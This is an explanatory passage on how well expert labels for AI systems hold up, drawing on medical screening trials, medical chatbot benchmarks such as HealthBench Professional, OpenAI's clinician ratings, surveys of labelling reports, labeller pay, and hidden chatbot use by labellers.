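| Remote, with feature checklist | 0.921 and 0.963 |

The panels that used a checklist needed fewer rounds to agree, presumably because a specialist who records "no haemorrhages" gives colleagues something definite to check. The checklist had no clear effect on the grades themselves, since the grades from the two panels without it fell between those from the two panels that used it.

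The kappas are very high partly because of how the researchers weighted disagreements. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so on a five-grade scale a one-grade disagreement carries a sixteenth of the penalty of a four-grade one. Two panels can therefore differ by one grade fairly often and still have a kappa above 0.9. Only one panel met in person, so nobody knows whether two such panels would have agreed any better. The result is still encouraging for labelling projects, which can rarely gather their experts in one room. Shrestha also advises against discussing every case live, because one forceful reader can sway the rest.

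### Checking readers against later cancers

Breast screening programmes can check readers' judgements against later diagnoses, which an expert panel cannot provide. When a woman develops symptoms months after a mammogram that looked normal and doctors find a cancer, programmes call it an interval cancer. They can count these cancers to estimate how many the readers missed.

The Swedish MASAI trial used this check to test AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) notes the trial's earlier findings that AI support reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected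 by 29%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

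The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates work out to roughly 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening.

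Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in one and 355 in the other. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might have grown too slowly to ever cause trouble. Early detection can help patients with the first kind but exposes those with the second to needless treatment. Sensitivity counts both kinds equally, but longer follow-up could help distinguish them.

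Even with this uncertainty, the trial could reveal cancers that experts' labels would have missed, because women with suspicious mammograms had further tests. If the researchers had instead treated the verdicts of ordinary double reading as correct, any cancer that only the AI-supported readers found would have counted as a false alarm. The trial also followed up the women whose mammograms had looked normal, which guards against verification bias.

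### Why most labels have no later outcome

A developer who collects labels on chatbot replies seldom has either check. Suppose a user describes chest pain, the chatbot recommends rest, and a physician marks the reply unsafe. The conversation ends there, and the developer usually doesn't learn whether the user was having a heart attack.

Even if the outcome were known, it would be weak evidence of the quality of that one reply. Dangerous advice often does no harm because the user ignores it or was never ill, and a patient can die after receiving good advice. Outcomes are more informative across many users. A company could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a chatbot and compare how many later needed emergency care. Such a trial would have to be large because serious outcomes are rare. The MASAI trial followed more than 105,000 women and had only about 175 interval cancers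 to compare.

Developers can check the labels on some model outputs against later outcomes. If code fails after release or a forecast turns out to be wrong, they can go back to the original labels and find out which experts had spotted the problem.

Outcomes can't settle every disagreement between experts, even in medicine. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathology experts reviewed ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. In all ten cases, doctors later removed more tissue and found no atypia or cancer in it, and the next mammogram was normal. These results don't show whether the first biopsy contained atypia, because the biopsy itself could have removed it all, so the experts still had to decide what counts as atypia.

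### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI borrowed several features of clinical review for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of the work that clinicians ask chatbots to do. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI released it in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, each task passed through three phases:

1. A physician held a conversation with a model, wrote a rubric for the next reply and rated the model's performance from 1 to 7.
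2. Another physician checked the realism and difficulty of the conversation and the quality of the rubric.
3. A final adjudication resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the medical content was accurate.

At least three physicians adjudicated each task, and 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. OpenAI started with 15,079 candidates and kept 525, or 3.5%. It also selected for difficulty, so the other 96.5% were not all rejected for poor labels. Hard cases are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as among the candidates, and about a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail.

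The process resembles peer review more than double reading, since the second physician examines an existing rubric instead of writing a separate one. A reviewer can easily spot a wrong criterion but may overlook a missing one. OpenAI could test whether this matters by having two physicians independently write rubrics for, say, 50 of the tasks and checking whether the choice of rubric changes the ranking of models.

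OpenAI also had physicians write replies to the tasks, to compare with the models' replies. Each physician worked in a relevant specialty, had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. GPT-5.4 graded all the replies. The table compares the physicians with GPT-5.4 itself and with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product built on GPT-5.4.

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
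|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The most striking result is for writing, but medical knowledge can't explain most of it. The product scored 30 points higher than the model it uses, so the difference must come from how the product handles documents. Document handling may also have lowered the physicians' scores. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, the product and the physicians were statistically tied.

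The benchmark corrects one weakness of the original HealthBench, which gave long answers more chances to earn points. A reply now loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points. But one model still grades every reply, including its own.

Models have since improved. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang et al., 2026) ran 22 newer models on the benchmark with the same grader. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7 on assessment and diagnosis tasks and 63.3 on tasks about planning and carrying out treatment. Seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on the criteria that tested gathering information and asking for clarification. In the original HealthBench, physicians disagreed most about missing context, so the labels may account for some of those low scores.

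*GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, raises the more basic objection that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's rubric criteria without giving a reason for each weight or linking it to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which grade the strength of the evidence behind their recommendations. This makes a criterion easier to trace and dispute. But guidelines give little help with many HealthBench Professional tasks, such as turning a messy conversation into a clear note. A reasonable compromise would be for physicians to cite a guideline wherever one exists and mark the other criteria as their own judgment.

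### What a clinician has and a labeller lacks

Clinical review often differs from labelling most in the information available to the experts. In *The influence of ultra widefield fluorescein angiography on the diagnosis and management*, Scripsema (2025) reports that when experts judging retinal images also received pictures taken with a dye that shows up the blood vessels, their sensitivity rose from 36% to 69% and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.29 to 0.44. In 39% of responses, they switched from watching the patient to recommending treatment. Having more experts vote on the original images could hardly have achieved this.

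With only the original images, 40% of the experts did not ask for the dye test, but 80% found it useful once they had it. Asking labellers whether they need more context is therefore a weak safeguard. It would be better to give some of them the full history and measure how many labels change.

Medical AI studies often use clinicians as labellers. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software on 21,581 X-rays from 20 countries. Two specialists read each X-ray, and a third settled disagreements. The readers could not see the AI's output, which protected them from automation bias, but they also had no patient history, earlier reports, CT scans or follow-up.

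The two readers disagreed in only 4.74% of cases, but they could have made many of the same mistakes. One of the 18 conditions was tuberculosis, which doctors normally confirm with a laboratory test. The software's high score for tuberculosis shows that it agrees with specialists about which X-rays look like the disease, not how many of those patients had it. Sultan and colleagues at least describe their procedure fully. Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of chest X-ray software and found that 37% left part of their procedure unreported.

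Shrestha advises developers of medical devices to use an objective diagnosis where they can, writing that "it is hard to argue with the pathology result". Elmore and colleagues' figures suggest limiting that advice, because pathology is a strong standard for distinguishing invasive cancer, on which 96% of readings matched the panel, but a much weaker one for atypia.

Clinicians also get feedback that labellers rarely receive. A radiologist can learn that a biopsy found no cancer, or that a patient later returned with cancer, whereas a labeller may learn only that a senior reviewer chose a different label. This teaches the labeller to agree with the reviewer. Experience may also help. In the breast study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. But hospitals may also send more cases to pathologists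 who are already good at reading them.

Responsibility for patients affects what a judgment means. A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy may call it atypia so that the patient gets closer follow-up, which makes the diagnosis both a description and a decision about care. Elmore and colleagues did not tell participants whether to consider treatment, and they suggest this is one reason test diagnoses might differ from those in practice. A labeller has a guideline and often a quota, and no patient will suffer if one label is wrong. The lack of consequences for patients can encourage haste, but it also removes legal worries like those of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study.

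A labelling guideline should state the purpose of the label. "Unsafe" might mean that a reply contains a medical error, or that the company should block it. A physician could sensibly find an error in a reply and still not want it blocked, for example when the reply gets a minor detail wrong but persuades someone to call an ambulance.

### Routine records as labels

Hospitals already hold millions of expert judgments, made with the patient's history at hand and across the usual mix of cases. Using them costs far less than hiring specialists to label images again. AuntMinnie's *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?* describes a British team that collected 1.94 million radiologists' reports from six hospitals and wrote a program to convert them into labels for 37 findings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a similar program that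 produced training labels for software that puts urgent X-rays first in the queue.

These reports are awkward as labels because they were written to answer a doctor's question. A radiologist looking for a broken rib may not mention an old scar on the lung. If the program treats unmentioned findings as absent, the classifier learns that such scars are normal. A doctor who has the earlier report can use "No change since last week", but the program can't extract a finding from it.

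Labels based partly on a patient's history can also mislead a classifier. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may report a faint shadow as pneumonia and be right. A classifier that is given only the image has to learn a diagnosis that the image alone doesn't support. It may diagnose pneumonia too often from faint shadows or rely on irrelevant clues, such as the type of imaging machine used for very sick patients.

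Screening programmes produce records that are easier to use, because graders check every image for the same disease and record a grade. In an Indian programme, trained optometrists or ophthalmologists graded retinal images twice, and a senior specialist settled disagreements. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* used the final grades to develop and test a classifier.

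The records are a less reliable test of the AI when it influences which grades get a second review. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* accepted some images' grades without adjudication if the algorithm and the human grader agreed. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, an English study, sent disagreements between the software and the screening service to arbitration. Arbitrators who see only disagreements never review the mistakes that the grader and software share, so those mistakes count as correct unless someone also checks a sample of the agreements.

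Routine records are therefore better suited to training than to testing. For testing, researchers can look for records with a better-supported diagnosis than the original report, such as one based on a CT scan taken soon after an X-ray. But doctors order CT scans mostly for patients they are worried about, so researchers would learn little about other patients from a test limited to this group.

Developers face a similar problem if they train a chatbot on doctors' replies to patients' messages. A doctor who writes "stay on the same dose" can see the patient's blood results and list of medicines. A chatbot trained to imitate that reply may give the same advice to someone whose results it has never seen.

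## Developers' reports and surveys of labelling work

Most expert labelling happens inside companies, which rarely publish controlled comparisons. Outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts, reviews of what published papers disclose, and surveys of the labellers.

### OpenAI's clinician programme

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it had changed ChatGPT's replies to users in distress. The work covered psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of such conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want, and outside experts reviewed its definitions. It then used the guides to train the model and measure its behaviour.

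The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. At least 170 participants rated replies, wrote ideal ones, analysed the model's replies or gave general advice. OpenAI does not report how many of them rated replies, so the number of raters could be much smaller.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. The table compares their ratings with OpenAI's two other measures. The percentages are reductions in unwanted replies, and those for the automated test are calculated from its compliance scores.

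| Area | Expert ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with the August GPT-5 | Live traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 89% (compliance rose from 27% to 92%) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 61% (77% to 91%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 94% (50% to 97%) | About 80% |

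The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, but the baseline for the other two measures was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. The rise from 27% to 92% therefore can't confirm the experts' 39% reduction.

The baselines probably don't explain the whole gap. The new model failed 8% of the automated test. If the experts had counted the same faults in the same conversations, a 39% reduction would put GPT-4o's failure rate at about 13%, compared with 73% for the August GPT-5. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been that much better, so the experts were probably applying a different standard or reading different conversations. Self-harm and suicide also had the largest improvement in the expert ratings but the smallest in the automated test.

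The automated test may also overstate the new model's performance, because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to define a compliant reply. The expert ratings are a more independent check, although clinicians from the same network also wrote ideal replies. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimates for live traffic avoid that problem but depend on finding the relevant conversations among a vast number of others.

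### Reading the experts' agreement

The clinicians gave the same verdict 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good this is depends on how often they marked replies undesirable, which OpenAI does not report. If they did so half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42–0.54, indicating moderate agreement. If they marked only 20% undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09–0.28, indicating very little agreement beyond chance.

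The missing rate also makes the 39% reduction hard to judge. It could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. If the 677 replies were independent and split evenly between the two models, chance would be very unlikely to explain the first fall but could explain the second.

Disagreement between experts may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose the true rate of undesirable replies fell from 40% to 20%, and each expert was right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model. Two such experts would agree on about 75% of replies, within OpenAI's range. Each would mark 43% of the old model's replies and 29% of the new one's as undesirable, so the rate would appear to fall by about a third instead of half. A shared preference for the new model's style could instead make the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI does not report whether the clinicians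 knew which model had written each reply.

### What caused the improvement

OpenAI's figures show that the model's replies changed, but not how much of the change came from expert labels. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides the clinicians' contribution. Around the time of the update, OpenAI also made its goals for the model's behaviour more explicit, expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. The hotlines and reminders may have helped users without affecting the experts' ratings.

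OpenAI could isolate the effect of expert data by training two copies of the same model, one on the clinicians' ideal replies and ratings, and the other on replies and ratings that a language model produced from the same guides. Clinicians who had not contributed to the training could then rate both copies' replies without knowing which copy wrote each one. The comparison would also show whether the clinicians helped mainly through their labels or through their review of the definitions.

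### The Thomson workflow

Thomson Reuters has described its labelling procedure in more detail. Experts first label items independently, then discuss only those they disagree on. Chen and colleagues, who call the second step targeted reconciliation, attribute the procedure's value to this order. Automated graders are then tested against the resulting labels rather than against a majority vote or one expert's opinion.

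If two experts label 1,000 items and disagree on 200, they can discuss those 200 instead of all 1,000, though a manager should still add a random sample of the other 800 to catch mistakes both experts made.

The procedure also uses a language model to draft the guidelines from the task definition, the available labels and known difficult cases. A person revises the draft against a list of common faults, and a model then checks for any that remain. Chen and colleagues don't trust a model alone to notice ethical oversights or unconscious bias. The procedure later uses the experts' disagreements to revise both the guidelines and the automated grader's criteria, since a distinction that experts disagree on is likely to be hard for a grader too.

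Chen and colleagues recommend all this from experience, and their description of the workflow includes no agreement figures with or without it. Two benchmarks that used similar steps do report agreement from before adjudication:

- For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports written by AI agents, ten labellers educated to PhD level judged 3,695 pairings of a report with a criterion. Two labelled each pairing independently, and a third settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.84.
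- For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI investment advisers, experts revised the guidelines, and two labellers repeated a blind pilot until their agreement was stable. In the main round, weighted kappa was 0.75 for logic and 0.71 for realism.

The *DRBench Pro* labellers checked whether a report stated a particular piece of knowledge, which is easier to verify than whether a conversation is realistic, so their higher kappa doesn't show that their procedure was better. All of their pairings also came from only 12 reports, so the kappa might change with a different set.

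*ShiJianBench* also reports a test in which two people who had not helped develop the guidelines labelled 30 random conversations. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, which suggests that people could learn the standard from the written guidelines without the pilot discussions. Thirty conversations are too few to show that the newcomers agreed better than the original pair, but the test is small enough for most projects to copy.

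Chen and colleagues also found experts useful for more than labelling. Their core team of experts pointed out faults in data collection plans and proposed new training tasks, and two of the resulting datasets have experts as co-authors. A company that hires specialists through a distant vendor, one batch at a time, may never hear such suggestions.

### What published studies leave out

Reviews of published work show how often readers can check who labelled the data and how well the labellers agreed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* covers 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 datasets of cervical cell images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 approved products that analyse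 eye images and 167 datasets used to test their accuracy.

| Detail reported | Language-processing tasks | Cervical cytology datasets | Eye-image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' expertise or profession | 86.5% | 96.4% | 84% |
| Number of labellers | 65% (per item) | 75% | 68% |
| A measure of agreement | 40% | 14.3% | Not counted |

In all three fields, authors usually describe their labellers in general terms but less often give the details needed to judge the labels. The 40% for language-processing tasks is calculated from the review's counts. It slightly understates good practice because it includes tasks with a single labeller, where agreement between labellers could not be measured.

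The 86.5% figure for expertise overstates how often it is reported where it could matter, because it includes about 1,060 tasks that the review classed as needing no specialist knowledge. Among the other 1,600 or so, expertise is missing from 22% of descriptions. Only 18.7% of all tasks had any description of the labellers' training, and 34.1% had guidelines detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work.

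Language-processing researchers increasingly use specialist labellers. The share of tasks with highly expert labellers rose from 19% in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025, while the share using crowd workers fell from 47% to 25%. Reporting has also improved, with the share of tasks with no information about pay falling from 62.5% to 36.7%. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their labelling, but the review found no sign that reporting improved faster afterwards.

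Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output documented that work less fully than papers that built datasets. They most often omitted recruitment, pay, training and quality checks. When a paper claims that experts preferred one model to another, readers may therefore know almost nothing about the people who compared them.

The review's labels are uncertain. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details from the papers after being tested on 72 tasks that people had labelled and adjudicated. Overall, it matched the final human labels about as often as two people matched each other. But on the labellers' level of expertise, it matched them only 53% of the time, and two people agreed only 52% of the time. The growth in expert labelling is large enough to be credible, but the exact percentages are rough. The review also selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human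 labelling, so reporting elsewhere may be worse. A detail missing from a paper doesn't prove that the researchers skipped that step.

### Agreement figures in medical datasets

The 14.3% figure for cervical cytology represents four datasets, and only two of them included a measure of how often people agreed. For one, kappas ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 among 16 screeners. For the other, agreement was 94% on whether a lesion was present and 74% on which of eight categories applied. The remaining two had only rules for building the dataset. One rule required complete agreement before an image was included, and the other set a threshold for merging overlapping boxes drawn around the same cell.

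Requiring complete agreement can also make a classifier look more accurate than it would be on all the cells a laboratory examines, because it excludes borderline cells, which are hard for both software and people.

Another eight datasets mentioned a consensus process without a figure, and 11 said nothing about agreement. Including those already mentioned, the counts add up to 23, so Sultana and colleagues leave five datasets unexplained. The labels were based on experts' consensus in 14 datasets, on one expert's reading in five, and on tissue examination, a stronger standard, in only three. SIPaKMeD, a widely used public dataset, has no agreement figure, which adds uncertainty to the results of every classifier that researchers test on it.

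The eye-image products matter more immediately because regulators have approved them for use on patients. Of the test datasets, 17% were labelled by one person, 26% by two and 25% by three or more. Ong and colleagues could not determine the number for the remaining third. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described them only as "trained" or "experienced", without stating their years of practice or familiarity with the task.

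In some studies with one grader, cases got a second review only when the grader and the product disagreed, which can raise the product's score but never lower it.

Ong and colleagues asked the manufacturers for missing information, but 18 of the 28 did not reply. Seven of the 36 products had no published evidence of performance. The review covers only the evidence that doctors and hospitals can check for themselves, and regulators may have seen studies that the public has not.

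### How companies recruit and pay labellers

Developers often hire labellers through other firms. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 such vendors each. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama employ or contract workers to serve clients. Platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI offer individual projects or tasks to large pools of online workers. Some developers work more closely with their labellers, as OpenAI does with its physician network and Thomson Reuters does with its core team.

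Paying by the task rewards speed. A physician who earns $20 for each reply reviewed makes $100 an hour at 12 minutes a reply and $200 an hour at six. If the physician spends the extra six minutes rereading a long conversation to check for a forgotten allergy, their hourly pay halves, and the company may never notice the extra care.

Detailed evidence about conditions comes mostly from general data workers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The workers were employed by 28 vendors in jobs such as search quality rater, AI trainer and language-model evaluator. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Full-time employees earned a median of $21.00 an hour, independent contractors $20.50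 and part-time employees $14.60.

Two-thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker had been with the same employer for a year. Some workers also complained about unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics. Some who rated AI replies were frustrated that they couldn't give feedback detailed enough to improve the product.

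The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions. The survey is good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are across the industry. It was not designed to study licensed professionals. Neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues report what they paid each expert. Thomson's estimated total development cost of about $40 million includes an unspecified amount for the experts' pay.

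Credentials alone don't distinguish specialists from other data workers. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey that more than 5,000 people completed as a small task on labour platforms. Many were highly educated but, according to Ter Hoeven, who led the research, they often struggled to enter the ordinary labour market, for example because they were migrants or cared for relatives. A vendor could truthfully describe such a workforce as highly qualified even if few of them were trained in the subject they were labelling.

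### Working conditions and label quality

In the US survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those with an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. These are workers' opinions about quality, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not test the labels.

The evidence that poor instructions harm labels is much stronger. Nakamura and colleagues more than doubled their own agreement on one task by rewriting the definitions, and the TikTok study's first, vaguer question produced very low agreement between crowd workers. So companies that give labellers too little guidance are probably getting worse data, whatever they pay.

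In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on an AI's estimate when they had less time. This suggests that short deadlines make wrong AI suggestions more dangerous, but it does not show how much deadlines reduce the accuracy of labellers who work without suggestions. A time limit based on the average task is likely to do most harm on unusually long or difficult items, which are often the ones a developer most needs an expert to judge.

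The effect of low pay is plausible but less certain. Workers who earn too little may hurry, take several jobs or leave just after learning the guidelines. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate workers had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and the task was short, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a company doubled its experts' hourly rate or paid them to train.

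Vendors could settle much of this by experiment. They could randomly give some experts twice the usual time per item, or pay some by the hour and others by the task, and have a separate panel judge a sample of the labels. Because vendors already record how long each task takes, the main extra work would be the panel's judging.

### Labellers who secretly use AI

A labeller under time pressure can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports a small experiment in which 44 crowd workers summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers used the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries to estimate that 33–46% of the summaries involved a language model.

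In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the same researchers and several colleagues estimated that the rate of AI use was about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut the rate by about half. Summaries written with AI were high-quality but similar to one another, and asking workers not to use AI made summaries somewhat less informative.

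Both estimates date from 2023, when chatbots were less capable and less widely used than they are now, and neither should be taken as the current rate among doctors or lawyers. Specialists can rely more on their own knowledge than on a chatbot, and they have more to lose if a client catches them using one. But a second specialist's opinion is expensive, so clients may be less likely to check their work.

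Secret AI use by experts does the most damage when their labels are meant to test a model. Suppose a model matches careful experts on 70% of items, and two experts match each other on 74%. Each expert then secretly copies the model's answer on a random 30% of items. The model now appears to match the experts on 79% of items, because some of the labels are its own answers. Agreement between the experts rises only to about 75%, so the usual quality check would barely change.

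Experts' use of AI is harder to detect in labels than in summaries, because a tick beside "unsafe" has no writing style. The comparison that reveals the influence of openly provided suggestions also works here, if experts label a random part of the test set under supervision and without access to AI. They need the same amount of time per item as the unsupervised experts, because otherwise haste could cause a difference in the model's scores.
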